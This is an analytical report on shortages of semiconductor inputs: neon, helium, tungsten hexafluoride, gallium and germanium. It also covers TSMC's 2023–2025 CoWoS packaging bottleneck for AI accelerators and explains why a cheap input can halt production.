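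Estimates of Ukraine's share vary widely, partly because they measure different things. TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022) attributes 45 to 54 percent of semiconductor-grade neon to Ingas and Cryoin, based on figures from the companies and the market researcher Techcet. The Royal Society of Chemistry puts Ukraine's share of high-purity neon at about half. SPIE's *Supplying noble gases for photonics in war time* gives 50 to 70 percent for neon of all kinds. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Crisis in Ukraine Spells More Trouble for Semiconductor Supply* gives the highest figures, about 70 percent of the global supply and, historically, as much as 90 percent of the neon used by US chipmakers.

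Before the war, Ingas made 15,000 to 20,000 cubic meters of neon a month and Cryoin 10,000 to 15,000, for a combined 300,000 to 420,000 a year. Chipmakers used about 540 tonnes of neon in 2021, or 600,000 cubic meters at 0 °C. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine Halts Output of Neon Gas, Chip Production at Risk* assumes that 75 percent of the two companies' output went to chipmakers and calculates that this was 49 percent of the neon chipmakers used, but it converts the tonnes into too small a volume. With the correct volume and the full range of output, the same assumption gives a rough share of 38 to 53 percent.

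The 70 percent figure for Ukraine's share of the neon market looks too high for 2021. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry, about 70 percent of all neon goes into excimer lasers. If nearly all of those lasers are in fabs, the whole market was about 860,000 cubic meters, and Ingas and Cryoin supplied 35 to 49 percent of it. A third Ukrainian producer, Iceblick, would have had to make at least 180,000 cubic meters a year to bring the country's share to 70 percent. The figure may have been right before 2014, when there were fewer producers outside Ukraine.

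### The neon shortages of 2014 and 2022

Neon prices first surged after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. The US International Trade Commission estimated the increase at about 600 percent. DeCarlo and Goodman's *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* attributes part of the shortage to delayed shipments and problems at the Russia-Ukraine border.

Neon supply was tight again before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists among the causes China's restrictions on industry to reduce air pollution for the Winter Olympics. The price of ordinary neon in China rose from about 400 yuan per cubic meter in October 2021 to more than 1,600 in late February 2022. Cryoin stopped production on February 24, when Russia attacked Odesa, and Ingas had also stopped by March 11. The Ukrainian steelworks that supplied the crude gas closed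 too, so purifiers could not have operated normally even if their plants had been undamaged. In mid-2022 Russia, another large producer, announced export restrictions.

No chipmaker appears to have cut output for lack of neon. MIT Sloan Management Review was right that chipmaking depends on neon, but its warning that production would come "to an abrupt halt" without the gas was a poor guide to what would happen. Chipmakers had stocks, estimated at anywhere from weeks to months of supply, and the experience of 2014 had given them reason to find other suppliers.

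Chipmakers had also learned to use less neon. After the first shortage, Cymer and Gigaphoton, which make the lasers, introduced controls that replace less gas at a time. They advertised savings of as much as half, which would by itself offset the loss of half the supply. Used laser gas is still mostly neon, so a fab can also collect it, remove the fluorine and other impurities, and reuse it. In 2024, SK Hynix announced a system that recovers more than 70 percent of the neon. It came too late to help in 2022, but it would reduce the effect of another shortage.

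New production took longer to organize. The South Korean steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC had completed a neon plant in January 2022, a month before the invasion. It could make 22,000 cubic meters a year, about 16 percent of what South Korea needed. In October SK Hynix said 40 percent of its neon came from South Korea and it planned to reach 100 percent by 2024. The gas company Linde had added production in Texas after the first shortage. Chinese producers could expand the most, because China makes about half of the world's steel and already had many large air separation plants.

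Luck also helped, because memory makers cut production during the glut of 2022–2023 and so needed less neon while the new supply was arriving. Neon prices fell back in 2023. A longer chip boom would have put more strain on the neon supply.

### Qatari helium in 2026

Fabs use helium mainly because it conducts heat well and reacts with almost nothing. In many machines that etch or coat wafers, a thin layer of helium behind the wafer carries heat away and keeps the temperature even. Fabs also use it to find leaks and to carry other gases. Producers extract helium from natural gas. Before 2026, Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of its gas exports.

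In 2026, war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and production in Qatar. Taiwan was the most exposed of the large buyers. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, compared with 46 percent four years earlier. This category includes other gases, so helium's share may differ. South Korea depended less on Qatar but still needed to replace a large supplier quickly. Helium is harder to stockpile than neon or resin because most of it travels as a liquid that slowly boils away, and a shipping container keeps it for only about six weeks.

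The industrial gas company Nippon Sanso announced that it would raise its helium prices in Japan from July. Chiang (2026), in *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*, put the increase at more than 30 percent. On July 10 China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own supply. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took the ban as a sign that the Chinese government expected the risks to last.

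Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, found in customs data that by mid-July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. This is the best evidence about the effect on Korean fabs. It shows that buyers switched suppliers within months, but not whether they got as much helium as they wanted. No Korean chipmaker appears to have reported lost output, and there is no reliable estimate of any loss.

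The new arrangement carries its own risk, because chipmakers in all three places now rely heavily on the United States, as *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) noted at the end of July. In October the US Department of Energy classed helium as a critical material because of its role in chipmaking (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). As of December, it is unclear how far Qatari exports have recovered.

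### Did Japan stop making tungsten hexafluoride?

Chipmakers use tungsten hexafluoride gas to fill the tiny vertical holes that connect one layer of a chip to the next with tungsten. The gas reacts with hydrogen on the hot wafer and leaves a film of the metal. DRAM, processors and flash memory all need it. Flash memory needs the most, because its storage cells sit in tall stacks, and a 200-layer design requires about 200 rounds of deposition.

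China mines most of the world's tungsten. It put tungsten products under export controls in February 2025, about a year and a half after controlling gallium and germanium. In January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of any product with military uses if the buyer might strengthen Japan's armed forces. The ban formally still allowed sales to civilian gas producers, but China exported no high-purity tungsten powder to Japan from February to April, according to Huxiu's *中国钨粉出口管制引发日本六氟化钨产业震荡* (2026). Customs data in SMM's *Tungsten Hexafluoride Exports Declined 38.9% YoY, January-February 2026* (2026) show that exports of the finished gas, tungsten hexafluoride, to Japan also fell to zero in February.

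Two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, make about a quarter of the world's tungsten hexafluoride and buy almost all their tungsten from China. By April, Japanese suppliers had warned Korean chipmakers that supplies might be interrupted and that stocks would last only until mid-year, according to TrendForce's *Potential Supply Disruptions of Tungsten Hexafluoride from Japan* (2026). In June several outlets reported that both companies would permanently stop making the gas in July, including Zhao's *日本两厂7月停产在即，芯片制造关键气体六氟化钨价格暴涨200%*.

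The claim of a permanent halt is probably false. Huxiu traces it to a Korean trade report that Japanese suppliers were preparing to cut output in the second half of the year, and says English-language and then Chinese outlets exaggerated that report. Huxiu also reports that Kanto Denka told investors on June 8 that it could still buy tungsten, including recycled metal and supplies from other countries, and could keep producing.

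Kanto Denka's own forecasts also suggest that it did not plan a halt. Kanto Denka Kogyo's *2026年３月期 決算説明会* (2026), a May 25 investor presentation, does not mention one. The company expected specialty gas sales to rise from ¥42.9 billion to ¥65.5 billion in the year to March 2027, with higher sales in the second half than in the first. These figures cover all its specialty gases, so growth in the others could hide a fall in this one. But the company also expected tungsten costs to reduce its profits further between October and March, which would make little sense if it planned to stop using tungsten in July.

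The evidence on Central Glass is weaker. Its operating profit rose 149 percent in April–June 2026, mainly because of electronic materials and applied chemicals, according to Quartr's *Central Glass (4044) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That quarter ended just before the supposed halt, so its results can't establish whether the halt happened.

If both companies had stopped, the world would have lost 2,000 to 2,200 of its 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year, or 22 to 28 percent. This is an upper limit on the Japanese loss. The actual loss is unknown, and no chipmaker appears to have reported cutting production because of it.

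Replacing that much gas would be slow. A fab needs at least 18 months to approve a new supplier, because slightly impure gas can ruin millions of dollars' worth of wafers. The Chinese producer PERIC already sells to TSMC, Micron and SK Hynix, which avoids part of this delay. It can make 2,000 tonnes a year and plans to add 1,000 in 2027, which is about half of what the two Japanese companies make. Molybdenum can replace tungsten in a small part of flash memory, and Huxiu expects this use to reach only about 30 tonnes of molybdenum in 2027. Huxiu compares that directly with the weight of tungsten hexafluoride, which understates the effect. The 30 tonnes would replace roughly 90 tonnes of gas, or about 1 percent of demand, because molybdenum is about half as dense as tungsten and fluorine accounts for 38 percent of the gas's weight.

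Some of the reported price increases also need careful reading. TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200%* (2026) cites Chinese customs data that put the price at $149.79 per kilogram in April, 204 percent higher than in March but only 28 percent higher than a year earlier. Those percentages imply prices of about $49 in March and $117 in April 2025, so most of the jump was a recovery from an unusually low March price. Customs averages can also change with the mix of grades. By early June, however, sellers in China were quoting 2,200 to 3,000 yuan (more than $300) per kilogram for chip-grade gas. Zhao describes this as an increase of over 190 percent since early April, and Huxiu as a quadrupling.

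Supply was still tight in September, when Liu (2026) reported in *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* that tungsten prices had soared and memory makers' new capacity was driving up demand for the gas. Recycled tungsten may also have become harder for Japanese producers to buy. According to Argus Media, the United States required sellers of tungsten scrap to sell to US buyers for a year from August 27. US scrap exports in the first half of 2026 had almost equaled those for all of 2025, and Japan was among the largest customers. As of December, it is unclear how much Japanese output has fallen, if at all.

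### Why a cheap input can stop production

Suppose each wafer needs n units of a gas that costs p per unit, and everything else for the wafer costs c. If the fab can get N units of the gas, then

cost per wafer = c + pn

maximum number of wafers = N/n.

When pn is tiny compared with c, even a large increase in p barely changes the cost of a wafer. But if N falls by half, the maximum number of wafers falls by half, whether the gas accounts for 20 percent of the cost or 0.01 percent. Recycling and lasers that use less gas help by reducing n.

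The next table applies this to neon and tungsten hexafluoride. It assumes yearly use of 600,000 cubic meters of neon and 8,500 tonnes of tungsten hexafluoride, and compares the cost with worldwide chip sales of about $556 billion in 2021. The shares for 2026 are too high because chip sales have grown a great deal since 2021, and because most buyers have contracts and don't pay the latest quoted price.

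| Material and date | Price | Cost of a year's use | Share of 2021 chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon, October 2021 | 400 yuan/m³ | $38 million | 0.007% |
| Neon, late February 2022 | 1,600 yuan/m³ | $150 million | 0.03% |
| Tungsten hexafluoride, March 2026 | $49/kg | $0.4 billion | 0.08% |
| Tungsten hexafluoride, April 2026 | $150/kg | $1.3 billion | 0.2% |
| Tungsten hexafluoride, June 2026 (highest quote) | 3,000 yuan/kg | $3.7 billion | 0.7% |

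The neon prices are for an ordinary grade. Laser gas costs more, but even at ten times the ordinary price, the neon bill in February 2022 would have been only about 0.3 percent of chip sales.

These small shares also explain why the price of a scarce gas can rise so far. At the February 2022 price, each dollar of neon supported more than $3,500 of chip sales. Chipmakers would rather pay many times the usual price than leave their machines idle, so a higher price does little to reduce demand at first. But it makes recycling and expensive new sources worthwhile, and these ended the neon shortages.

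An input's share of costs is therefore a poor measure of the risk of losing its supply. According to Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, a disturbance to one input affects total output roughly in proportion to the input's share of sales. This holds for small disturbances, but when a large one affects an input that producers cannot replace, the loss can be hundreds of times what the input cost. The damage depends on whether the interruption outlasts the stocks and whether fabs can reduce their use enough and find enough new supply before the stocks run out.

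If chipmakers could not get the gas, chip prices would rise because chips were scarce, and the cost of the gas would have almost no effect. After the Thai floods, hard-drive shipments fell by a third and Western Digital's average price rose by half, which gives an idea of how large the effect of scarcity can be. In 1993, the expectation of lost output alone doubled some memory prices.

Memory prices confirm that the cost of neon itself hardly matters. DRAM prices fell by more than two-thirds in the two years after 2021, despite the neon shortage. In 2026 memory, helium and tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) have all become much more expensive, but AI demand explains most of the increase in memory prices. DIGITIMES's *AI memory demand lifts WF6 prices* (2026) reports that this demand has also raised the price of WF6, so gas and memory prices have risen together partly because demand for memory made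 the gas more expensive.

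## China's restrictions on gallium and germanium

Chinese export limits have kept gallium and germanium, which go into specialized chips and optical parts, scarce outside China for more than three years. The neon and resin shortages, by contrast, ended when plants restarted or other suppliers expanded. In May 2026 gallium cost about $2,400 per kilogram in Europe, almost nine times its price before the controls, while buyers inside China paid about $315. Processors and memory chips consist mostly of silicon and need little of either metal. AI data centers use the two metals mainly in optical links and power supplies.

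### By-products of aluminum and zinc

Bauxite, the ore of aluminum, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium. Some of the gallium dissolves in the caustic liquid that refineries use to extract alumina, and refineries can capture it by passing the liquid through a resin. Germanium comes mainly from zinc smelter residues and coal ash.

China made 900 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, about 99 percent of the world total, according to the US Geological Survey fact sheet *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Japan and Russia together made about 9 tonnes. China's share of germanium is less certain. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that most producers don't publish their output. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) gives China 92 percent of refining, while *Argus Non-Ferrous Markets* (Argus Media, 2026) gives it 60 to 70 percent of world capacity. The lower figure seems more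 plausible, since Belgium, Canada, Germany, Russia and the United States all process or recycle the metal commercially.

A refinery has little reason to process more bauxite for a few extra kilograms of gallium. It could recover more from the ore it already uses, because most of the gallium and germanium in mined ore goes to waste, but it would first have to install the equipment. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (USGS, 2024) estimated that a 10 percent rise in price increases the short-run supply of gallium by only about 4 percent and the short-run supply of germanium by about 7 percent.

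Most gallium plants outside China have closed. Chinese alumina refineries added gallium recovery with government encouragement, and around 2010 their output flooded the market. Kazakhstan stopped production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. New plants also need a good resin to extract gallium. One Chinese company, Sunresin, makes as much as 90 percent of the world's supply of this resin, according to *Beyond Rare Earths*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. China put gallium extraction technology under export control in January 2025, and industry sources reported that resin exports then stopped.

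### Which devices need the metals

Gallium arsenide works at high frequencies and emits light efficiently, so manufacturers use it for lasers, LEDs, and the radio chips in phones. Gallium nitride tolerates high voltages and switches quickly, which suits it to power converters and military radar. Germanium raises the refractive index of an optical fiber's core, which keeps the light inside. It also goes into infrared lenses, solar cells for satellites, and silicon-germanium chips that handle very fast signals.

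Some advanced processors have thin layers of silicon-germanium in their transistors, but the amounts are tiny. A 100-nanometer film of pure germanium covering an entire 300-millimeter wafer would weigh about 0.04 grams. Even at the European price of May 2026, that much germanium would cost 40 cents, though fabs waste some of the gas they use to deposit it.

Most of an AI data center's exposure to the restrictions is in the equipment around the processors. Servers exchange data over optical fiber, and a transceiver at each end converts electrical signals to light and back. Many short links use gallium arsenide lasers, and many transceivers contain silicon-germanium amplifiers. Gallium nitride transistors help convert incoming electricity to the voltages that servers need.

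Power supplies are easier to redesign than optical links. Engineers can use silicon transistors if they accept more waste heat, but copper cables can carry very fast signals only a few meters. Indium phosphide lasers can replace gallium arsenide ones in some links, but the light still has to travel through fiber, which is already the largest use of germanium in the United States. Argus Media's *AI-Driven Demand Surge for Minor Metals* lists gallium and germanium among the metals for which data centers are increasing demand. The USGS figures don't separate data centers from other users, so their share is hard to estimate.

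### Export licenses, a ban and a truce

On July 3, 2023, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licenses starting August 1 and would have to disclose who would use the metals and for what purpose. The announcement named no target country, but it followed US, Dutch and Japanese limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

China exported no gallium in August or September. Shipments resumed with 0.25 tonnes in October and 1.53 tonnes in November, according to SMM (2023), compared with average net exports of about 13 tonnes a month in 2022. The license system was a ban for some countries, since Wachtmeister found in Chinese customs data that the United States and the Netherlands received no gallium or germanium after it took effect. The Netherlands had previously received most of China's raw gallium exports.

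China formally banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States on December 3, 2024, a day after the US government tightened its chip controls. The ban also applied to anyone in another country who passed the metals on to US buyers. In May 2025, more than ten Chinese ministries began a joint campaign against smuggling.

China's exports of unwrought gallium, the raw metal, were on average 66 percent lower between January 2024 and October 2025 than before the controls. Exports of wrought gallium, metal already worked into another form, fell by only 4 percent. Germanium metal exports fell from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 18.8 tonnes in the same period of 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in the same period of 2025.

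Hart and Funaiole, in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, report that China's exports of unwrought gallium fell another 94 percent in 2025 and conclude that little Chinese gallium is reaching world markets. That conclusion is probably too strong for processed metal. SMM's *China's Gallium Exports Surge in July 2025 Amid Stringent Controls* (2025) reports that China exported 9 tonnes of wrought and unwrought gallium combined in July 2025 alone, which is a lot for such a small market.

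Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce on October 30, 2025, and in November China began a one-year suspension of its ban on sales to the United States. The Chinese order left in place the license requirement and a separate ban on sales to US military users, although the White House described the deal as the de facto removal of all Chinese controls imposed since 2023.

The suspension had little visible effect in its first months. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported that it had generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for gallium arsenide sales to the United States. Hart and Funaiole suggest that Chinese officials may have had a backlog of applications, worried about military uses, wanted to favor Chinese manufacturers, or wanted to keep their bargaining power. They find the backlog explanation less convincing the longer the delay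 lasts.

The suspension was due to end on November 27, 2026. Three days earlier, China extended it to January 27, 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Trump and Xi had met the week before (The News International, *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war*, 2026). Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) thought the new date roughly matched the timing of the trade truce. The ban on sales to military users remains (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). As of December, it is unclear whether civilian buyers in the United States are getting more gallium than they did in the spring.

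### Prices inside and outside China

The table shows prices per kilogram. The Chinese figures for 2023 and 2024 come from USGS's *Gallium* (2025), and those outside China come from CSIS, Hart and Funaiole, Tolcin and Argus Media. The first two gallium prices outside China are calculated from later prices and the percentage increases reported with them, so they are upper limits.

| Date | Gallium in China | Gallium outside China | Germanium in Europe |
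|---|---|---|---|
| Before the licenses | $240 (June 2023) | under $275 | $1,294 (2022 average) |
| Around the start of the US ban | $420 (October 2024) | under $620 (January 2025) | $3,150 (January 2025) |
| During the ban | no data | $687 (May 2025) | $5,380 (October 2025) |
| During the suspension, May 12, 2026 | about $315 | $2,300–2,500 | $10,300–11,000 |

The price of gallium in China rose at first, as buyers worried about future supply. It later fell because Chinese plants produced more than the country needed and Chinese solar-panel makers moved away from technologies that use gallium. Outside China, the price rose faster after the truce than before it. SMM's *Ex-China High-Purity Gallium Prices Continued to Rise Sharply* (2026) reported sales of purer gallium in Europe at about $2,350 in late May, so the Argus figure does not seem to be an outlier.

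Export controls explain less of the early rise in germanium prices, because much of it came in 2024, when the price in China was also rising. By May 2026, however, germanium cost only about $2,200 to $3,000 in China, roughly a quarter of the European price.

Spot prices overstate what most users paid, as they do for memory. US importers paid an average of $580 per kilogram for gallium in 2025, about 30 percent more than in 2024, while the European spot price peaked that year at more than four times its level before the controls.

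### How Chinese metal still reached US buyers

The United States imported 1.1 tonnes of Chinese gallium and 4.5 tonnes of Chinese germanium between the start of the controls and October 2024, according to US trade data cited in Fastmarkets' *China’s tighter gallium, germanium export controls*. Chinese customs recorded no direct shipments to the United States in that period. The US data list imports by country of origin, so the metal probably arrived through other countries.

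Belgium, already one of the main suppliers of germanium to the United States, bought much more of it from China after the licenses began. Those purchases fell to zero in May 2025, the month the campaign against smuggling started. This is weak evidence of evasion, because Belgium is home to Umicore, a large germanium refiner that would have needed the metal anyway. The evidence for gallium is more direct, because a US company reported in July 2025 that Chinese suppliers were labeling gallium as other materials and sending it through third countries.

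US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11 to 25 tonnes, even though less than 5 percent came from China. The main sources included Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which recover gallium from wafer makers' scrap. Most of that scrap started out as Chinese gallium. Imports exceeded US consumption by about 6 tonnes, but stocks at the companies that use gallium did not grow. Traders may have stored the difference, or the figures may count some of it twice, since one large supplier has plants in both the US and Canada.

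The United States buys more gallium in wafers than as metal. Gallium arsenide is about 48 percent gallium by weight, so the 110 tonnes of wafers imported in 2025 contained about 53 tonnes of gallium, compared with 19 tonnes of metal consumed. Wafer imports were 424 tonnes in 2022. Most of the decline came in 2023, when the controls applied for only five months, so weak demand for phones may have mattered more than the controls at first.

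### The Geological Survey's model of a full ban

In 2024 USGS estimated what would happen if China stopped all its net exports for a year, to every country. The first step is to find the new price outside China. For gallium, the model uses

s = (P′/P)^0.40 − (P′/P)^(−0.53).

P is the old price, P′ is the new price, and s is the supply still missing after buyers have used their available stocks, as a share of previous consumption outside China. The exponents measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. If the price rose to 2.6 times its old level, producers outside China would add 46 percent of the previous supply and buyers would use 39.5 percent less, together offsetting a loss of about 86 percent.

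The second step uses a table of what 405 US industries buy from one another. Within the limits of the remaining gallium, the model finds the pattern of production closest to the old one by minimizing the squared changes in sales and income. If only part of an industry uses gallium, that part shrinks first. The model also subtracts the higher cost of the metal from the profits of the companies that use it directly.

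A halt to gallium exports would reduce US GDP by $3.1 billion, or about 0.013 percent, according to one study, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. The $8 billion loss that CSIS cites from this study is the high case. Makers of chips and related devices would bear 46.5 percent of the loss. The rest would be spread across many industries, including circuit boards, car electronics and computers. Relative to its size, the photographic and photocopying equipment industry would lose the most.

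Germanium would become only 26 percent more expensive, mainly because other countries had more stocks and production of their own. The loss would be $0.4 billion, and no single industry would account for most of it. Chipmakers and makers of measuring instruments would lose the most in dollars, and lens makers the most relative to their size. If China stopped exporting both metals at once, the loss would be $3.4 billion, slightly less than the two separate losses combined, because some of the same companies would already have cut production.

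Higher prices account for only 6 percent of the estimated loss from gallium and 2 percent of the loss from germanium. Most of the loss comes from products that factories could no longer make without these metals, just as a fab cannot run without neon. The predicted GDP loss from gallium is about 200 times what the United States paid for imported gallium metal in 2025.

### What the model got wrong

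China never stopped exports to every country, yet prices rose far more than the model predicted for a complete halt.

| | Model, complete halt for a year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium price outside China | 2.6 times the old price | almost 9 times by May 2026 |
| Germanium price outside China | 1.26 times the old price | about 8 times by May 2026 |
| Gallium available to US buyers | 39.5% less | metal imports more than doubled in 2025 |
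| Germanium available to US buyers | 5.5% less | imports fell 25% in 2025 |

(The last figure combines germanium metal, which fell from 21 to 7 tonnes, and the germanium in imported dioxide, which rose from 11 to 17 tonnes.)

One reason is that the expected new supply did not arrive. In the model, nearly all the idle gallium capacity outside China is running again within a year. Schnebele estimates that plants in countries that have stopped production could still make about 100 tonnes a year, but primary output outside China stayed at 9 tonnes in 2025. Recycling may have grown, but Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, said a lack of scrap was limiting its business.

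Stocks also help less the longer a shortage lasts, because companies can use them only once. In the model, they could replace as much as 58 percent of China's germanium exports for a year, but the controls are now in their fourth year. The model also holds demand fixed, whereas buyers tried to build reserves and the US government set up a $12 billion program to stockpile minerals. Separately, a Tennessee mine that produced germanium-bearing zinc ore suspended operations in November 2023, which also hurt germanium supply.

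The predicted loss of output is harder to check, since 0.013 percent of GDP is smaller than the normal revisions to national statistics. US gallium consumption was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that US manufacturers had not yet lost much production. Germanium users were worse off. S&P Global cites an April 2025 survey in which US manufacturers reported "acute" shortages of critical minerals, particularly germanium.

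Either metal is unlikely to have changed the price of computing noticeably. If buyers had paid $2,400 per kilogram for all the gallium the world produced in 2025, they would have spent about $2.2 billion, equal to 0.4 percent of chip sales in 2021. A physical shortage of fiber or transceivers could slow data center construction, but the import and price figures do not show whether one has occurred.

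### New plants and recycling

The market outside China is small enough that several projects could supply a large part of it. In 2024, the owner of a zinc smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee, was considering a $150 million plant that could supply up to 80 percent of US consumption of both metals, or about 15 tonnes of gallium and 24 tonnes of germanium a year at recent rates of use. In late 2023, the operator of a new plant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo said it could supply 30 percent of the world's germanium from old smelter waste, or about 60 tonnes at 2022 production levels, but it was unclear whether production had begun.

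In November 2025 the US government awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana to recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. Companies have also announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* describes one project that aims for 50 tonnes a year, almost a third of China's net exports in 2022. Hart and Funaiole expect the plants with US government backing to reach full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest.

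Recycling can help sooner, but it has limits. Manufacturers already reuse scrap from making gallium arsenide wafers, and Japanese refiners get about 40 percent of their raw material from this scrap. Almost nobody recovers gallium from discarded products, but recyclers extract germanium from old military lenses and from waste from making optical fiber.

Investors also face the risk that the shortage could end suddenly. China's gallium plants can make 1,600 tonnes a year, 700 more than they did in 2025, so the government could flood the market by granting more export licenses. US production costs are more than 20 percent higher than China's, according to AlCircle. That difference hardly matters at $2,400 per kilogram, but it could make a new plant unprofitable at Chinese prices. Even if Chinese policy doesn't change, too many new plants could cause a glut. Ian Lange, an economist at the Colorado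 School of Mines, warned that "the market is so small it would crash."

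## The packaging shortage that limited AI accelerators, 2023–2025

In 2023 TSMC could make more AI processors than it could package. Packaging joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Few other products needed this kind of packaging, so there was little spare capacity when demand jumped. Packaging accounted for only about 4 percent of what buyers spent on AI chips in 2024 and 2025, but a shortage of it, like a shortage of neon, could limit production of a far more valuable product. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity roughly fivefold in two years, and by late 2025 HBM had become the tighter constraint.

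### From wafers to a finished accelerator

TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, on wafers using its 5- or 3-nanometer processes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack 8 or 12 layers of DRAM on a base die and connect the layers with vertical wires through the silicon, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains.

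TSMC joins these parts in a process called CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. I-Connect007's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* divides it into two stages. TSMC first mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. It then attaches the assembly to a substrate, which connects it to a circuit board. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the processor and its memory. TSMC does this work on 12-inch wafers, so the industry counts CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, as it does for fabs.

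High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes longer to make than any other part of an accelerator. It takes more than six months to go from blank wafer to finished stack, according to the market researcher TrendForce, cited by TweakTown. A logic wafer takes about three months. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, TSMC's customers then need one to four weeks to have the wafer tested and cut into dies, and about eight more weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. Memory and logic production can overlap, so an accelerator takes perhaps eight months to make.

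### Why packaging ran short first

In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), chief executive C. C. Wei said TSMC had no trouble making AI processors, but that CoWoS packaging capacity was very tight. AI processors brought in only about 6 percent of TSMC's revenue in July 2023. Demand for almost everything else was weak, and TSMC expected its total revenue to fall by about 10 percent that year. AI processors could therefore use fab capacity that makers of phone and PC chips did not need, but the CoWoS lines had no comparable spare capacity.

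CoWoS capacity in mid-2023 was about 8,000 wafers a month, and Nvidia had reportedly booked 40 percent of the coming year's supply, according to 3D InCites' *Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* (2023). TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reports that in September TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage on a sudden threefold increase in demand for CoWoS. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023), published the same month, put supply more than 20 percent below demand.

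TSMC had reason to be careful about expanding. Liu said in July that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI into the long term. The company still built far more than analysts had expected. The table compares the plans that 3D InCites reported in July 2023 with the later industry estimates that Epoch AI uses.

| End of year | Plan reported in July 2023 (wafers a month) | Later estimate (wafers a month) |
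|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11,000 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 14,500–16,600 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | no data | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | no data | 90,000–110,000 (forecast) |

TSMC doesn't publish these figures, so part of the difference may come from how analysts count capacity. Even so, the expansion was much faster than building a new fab would have allowed. TSMC already had a new packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, which it filled with rush-ordered equipment, and it added machines in Taichung.

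Forecasts of when the shortage would end varied. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion Supply Chain Analysis*, expected it to last through the second quarter of 2024. Wei expected some relief toward the end of 2024. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, reported Liu's estimate of a year and a half, or until about March 2025. Liu's estimate turned out to be the closest. In October 2024 TSMC was doubling capacity for the second year in a row and still expected demand to exceed supply (TrendForce, *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient*, 2024).

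### Who paid for the expansion?

TSMC paid for the plants and machines, and its total investment rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Packaging had once received less than 10 percent of the total. Shen reports in *TSMC expects 5% sequential revenue drop in 1Q25, plans record capex* that TSMC planned to spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2025 investment on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items together. That share of the 2025 total is between $4.1 billion and $8.2 billion, and packaging was only part of it.

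Customers reduced TSMC's risk by committing to buy. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* lists $16.1 billion in commitments for inventory and manufacturing capacity as of January 2024, and $5.0 billion in prepaid supply agreements. Nvidia doesn't say how much of either was for packaging, and some of the money probably went to memory makers.

Customers also covered the cost through the price they paid for packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $4.0 billion on CoWoS in 2024 and $8.3 billion in 2025. Worldwide spending on AI chips was about $120 billion and $196 billion in those years, according to its sales data. Because packaging was such a small part of the price, chip designers cared much more about getting enough of it than about what it cost. In July 2023, Wei called assurance of supply the most important thing for customers.

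### How Epoch AI estimates the use of each input

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's CoWoS, HBM and advanced logic these four companies used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It starts with the number of chips each company sold, which it infers mainly from revenue. It adds chips that were unfinished or unsold, and moves each chip's use of inputs back to the time when the factory needed them. For packaging, the calculation is then

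wafers used = chips / (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

share of capacity = wafers used / wafers available.

The calculation for logic is similar but also accounts for faulty dies. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars by multiplying the gigabytes in each chip by an estimated price per gigabyte.

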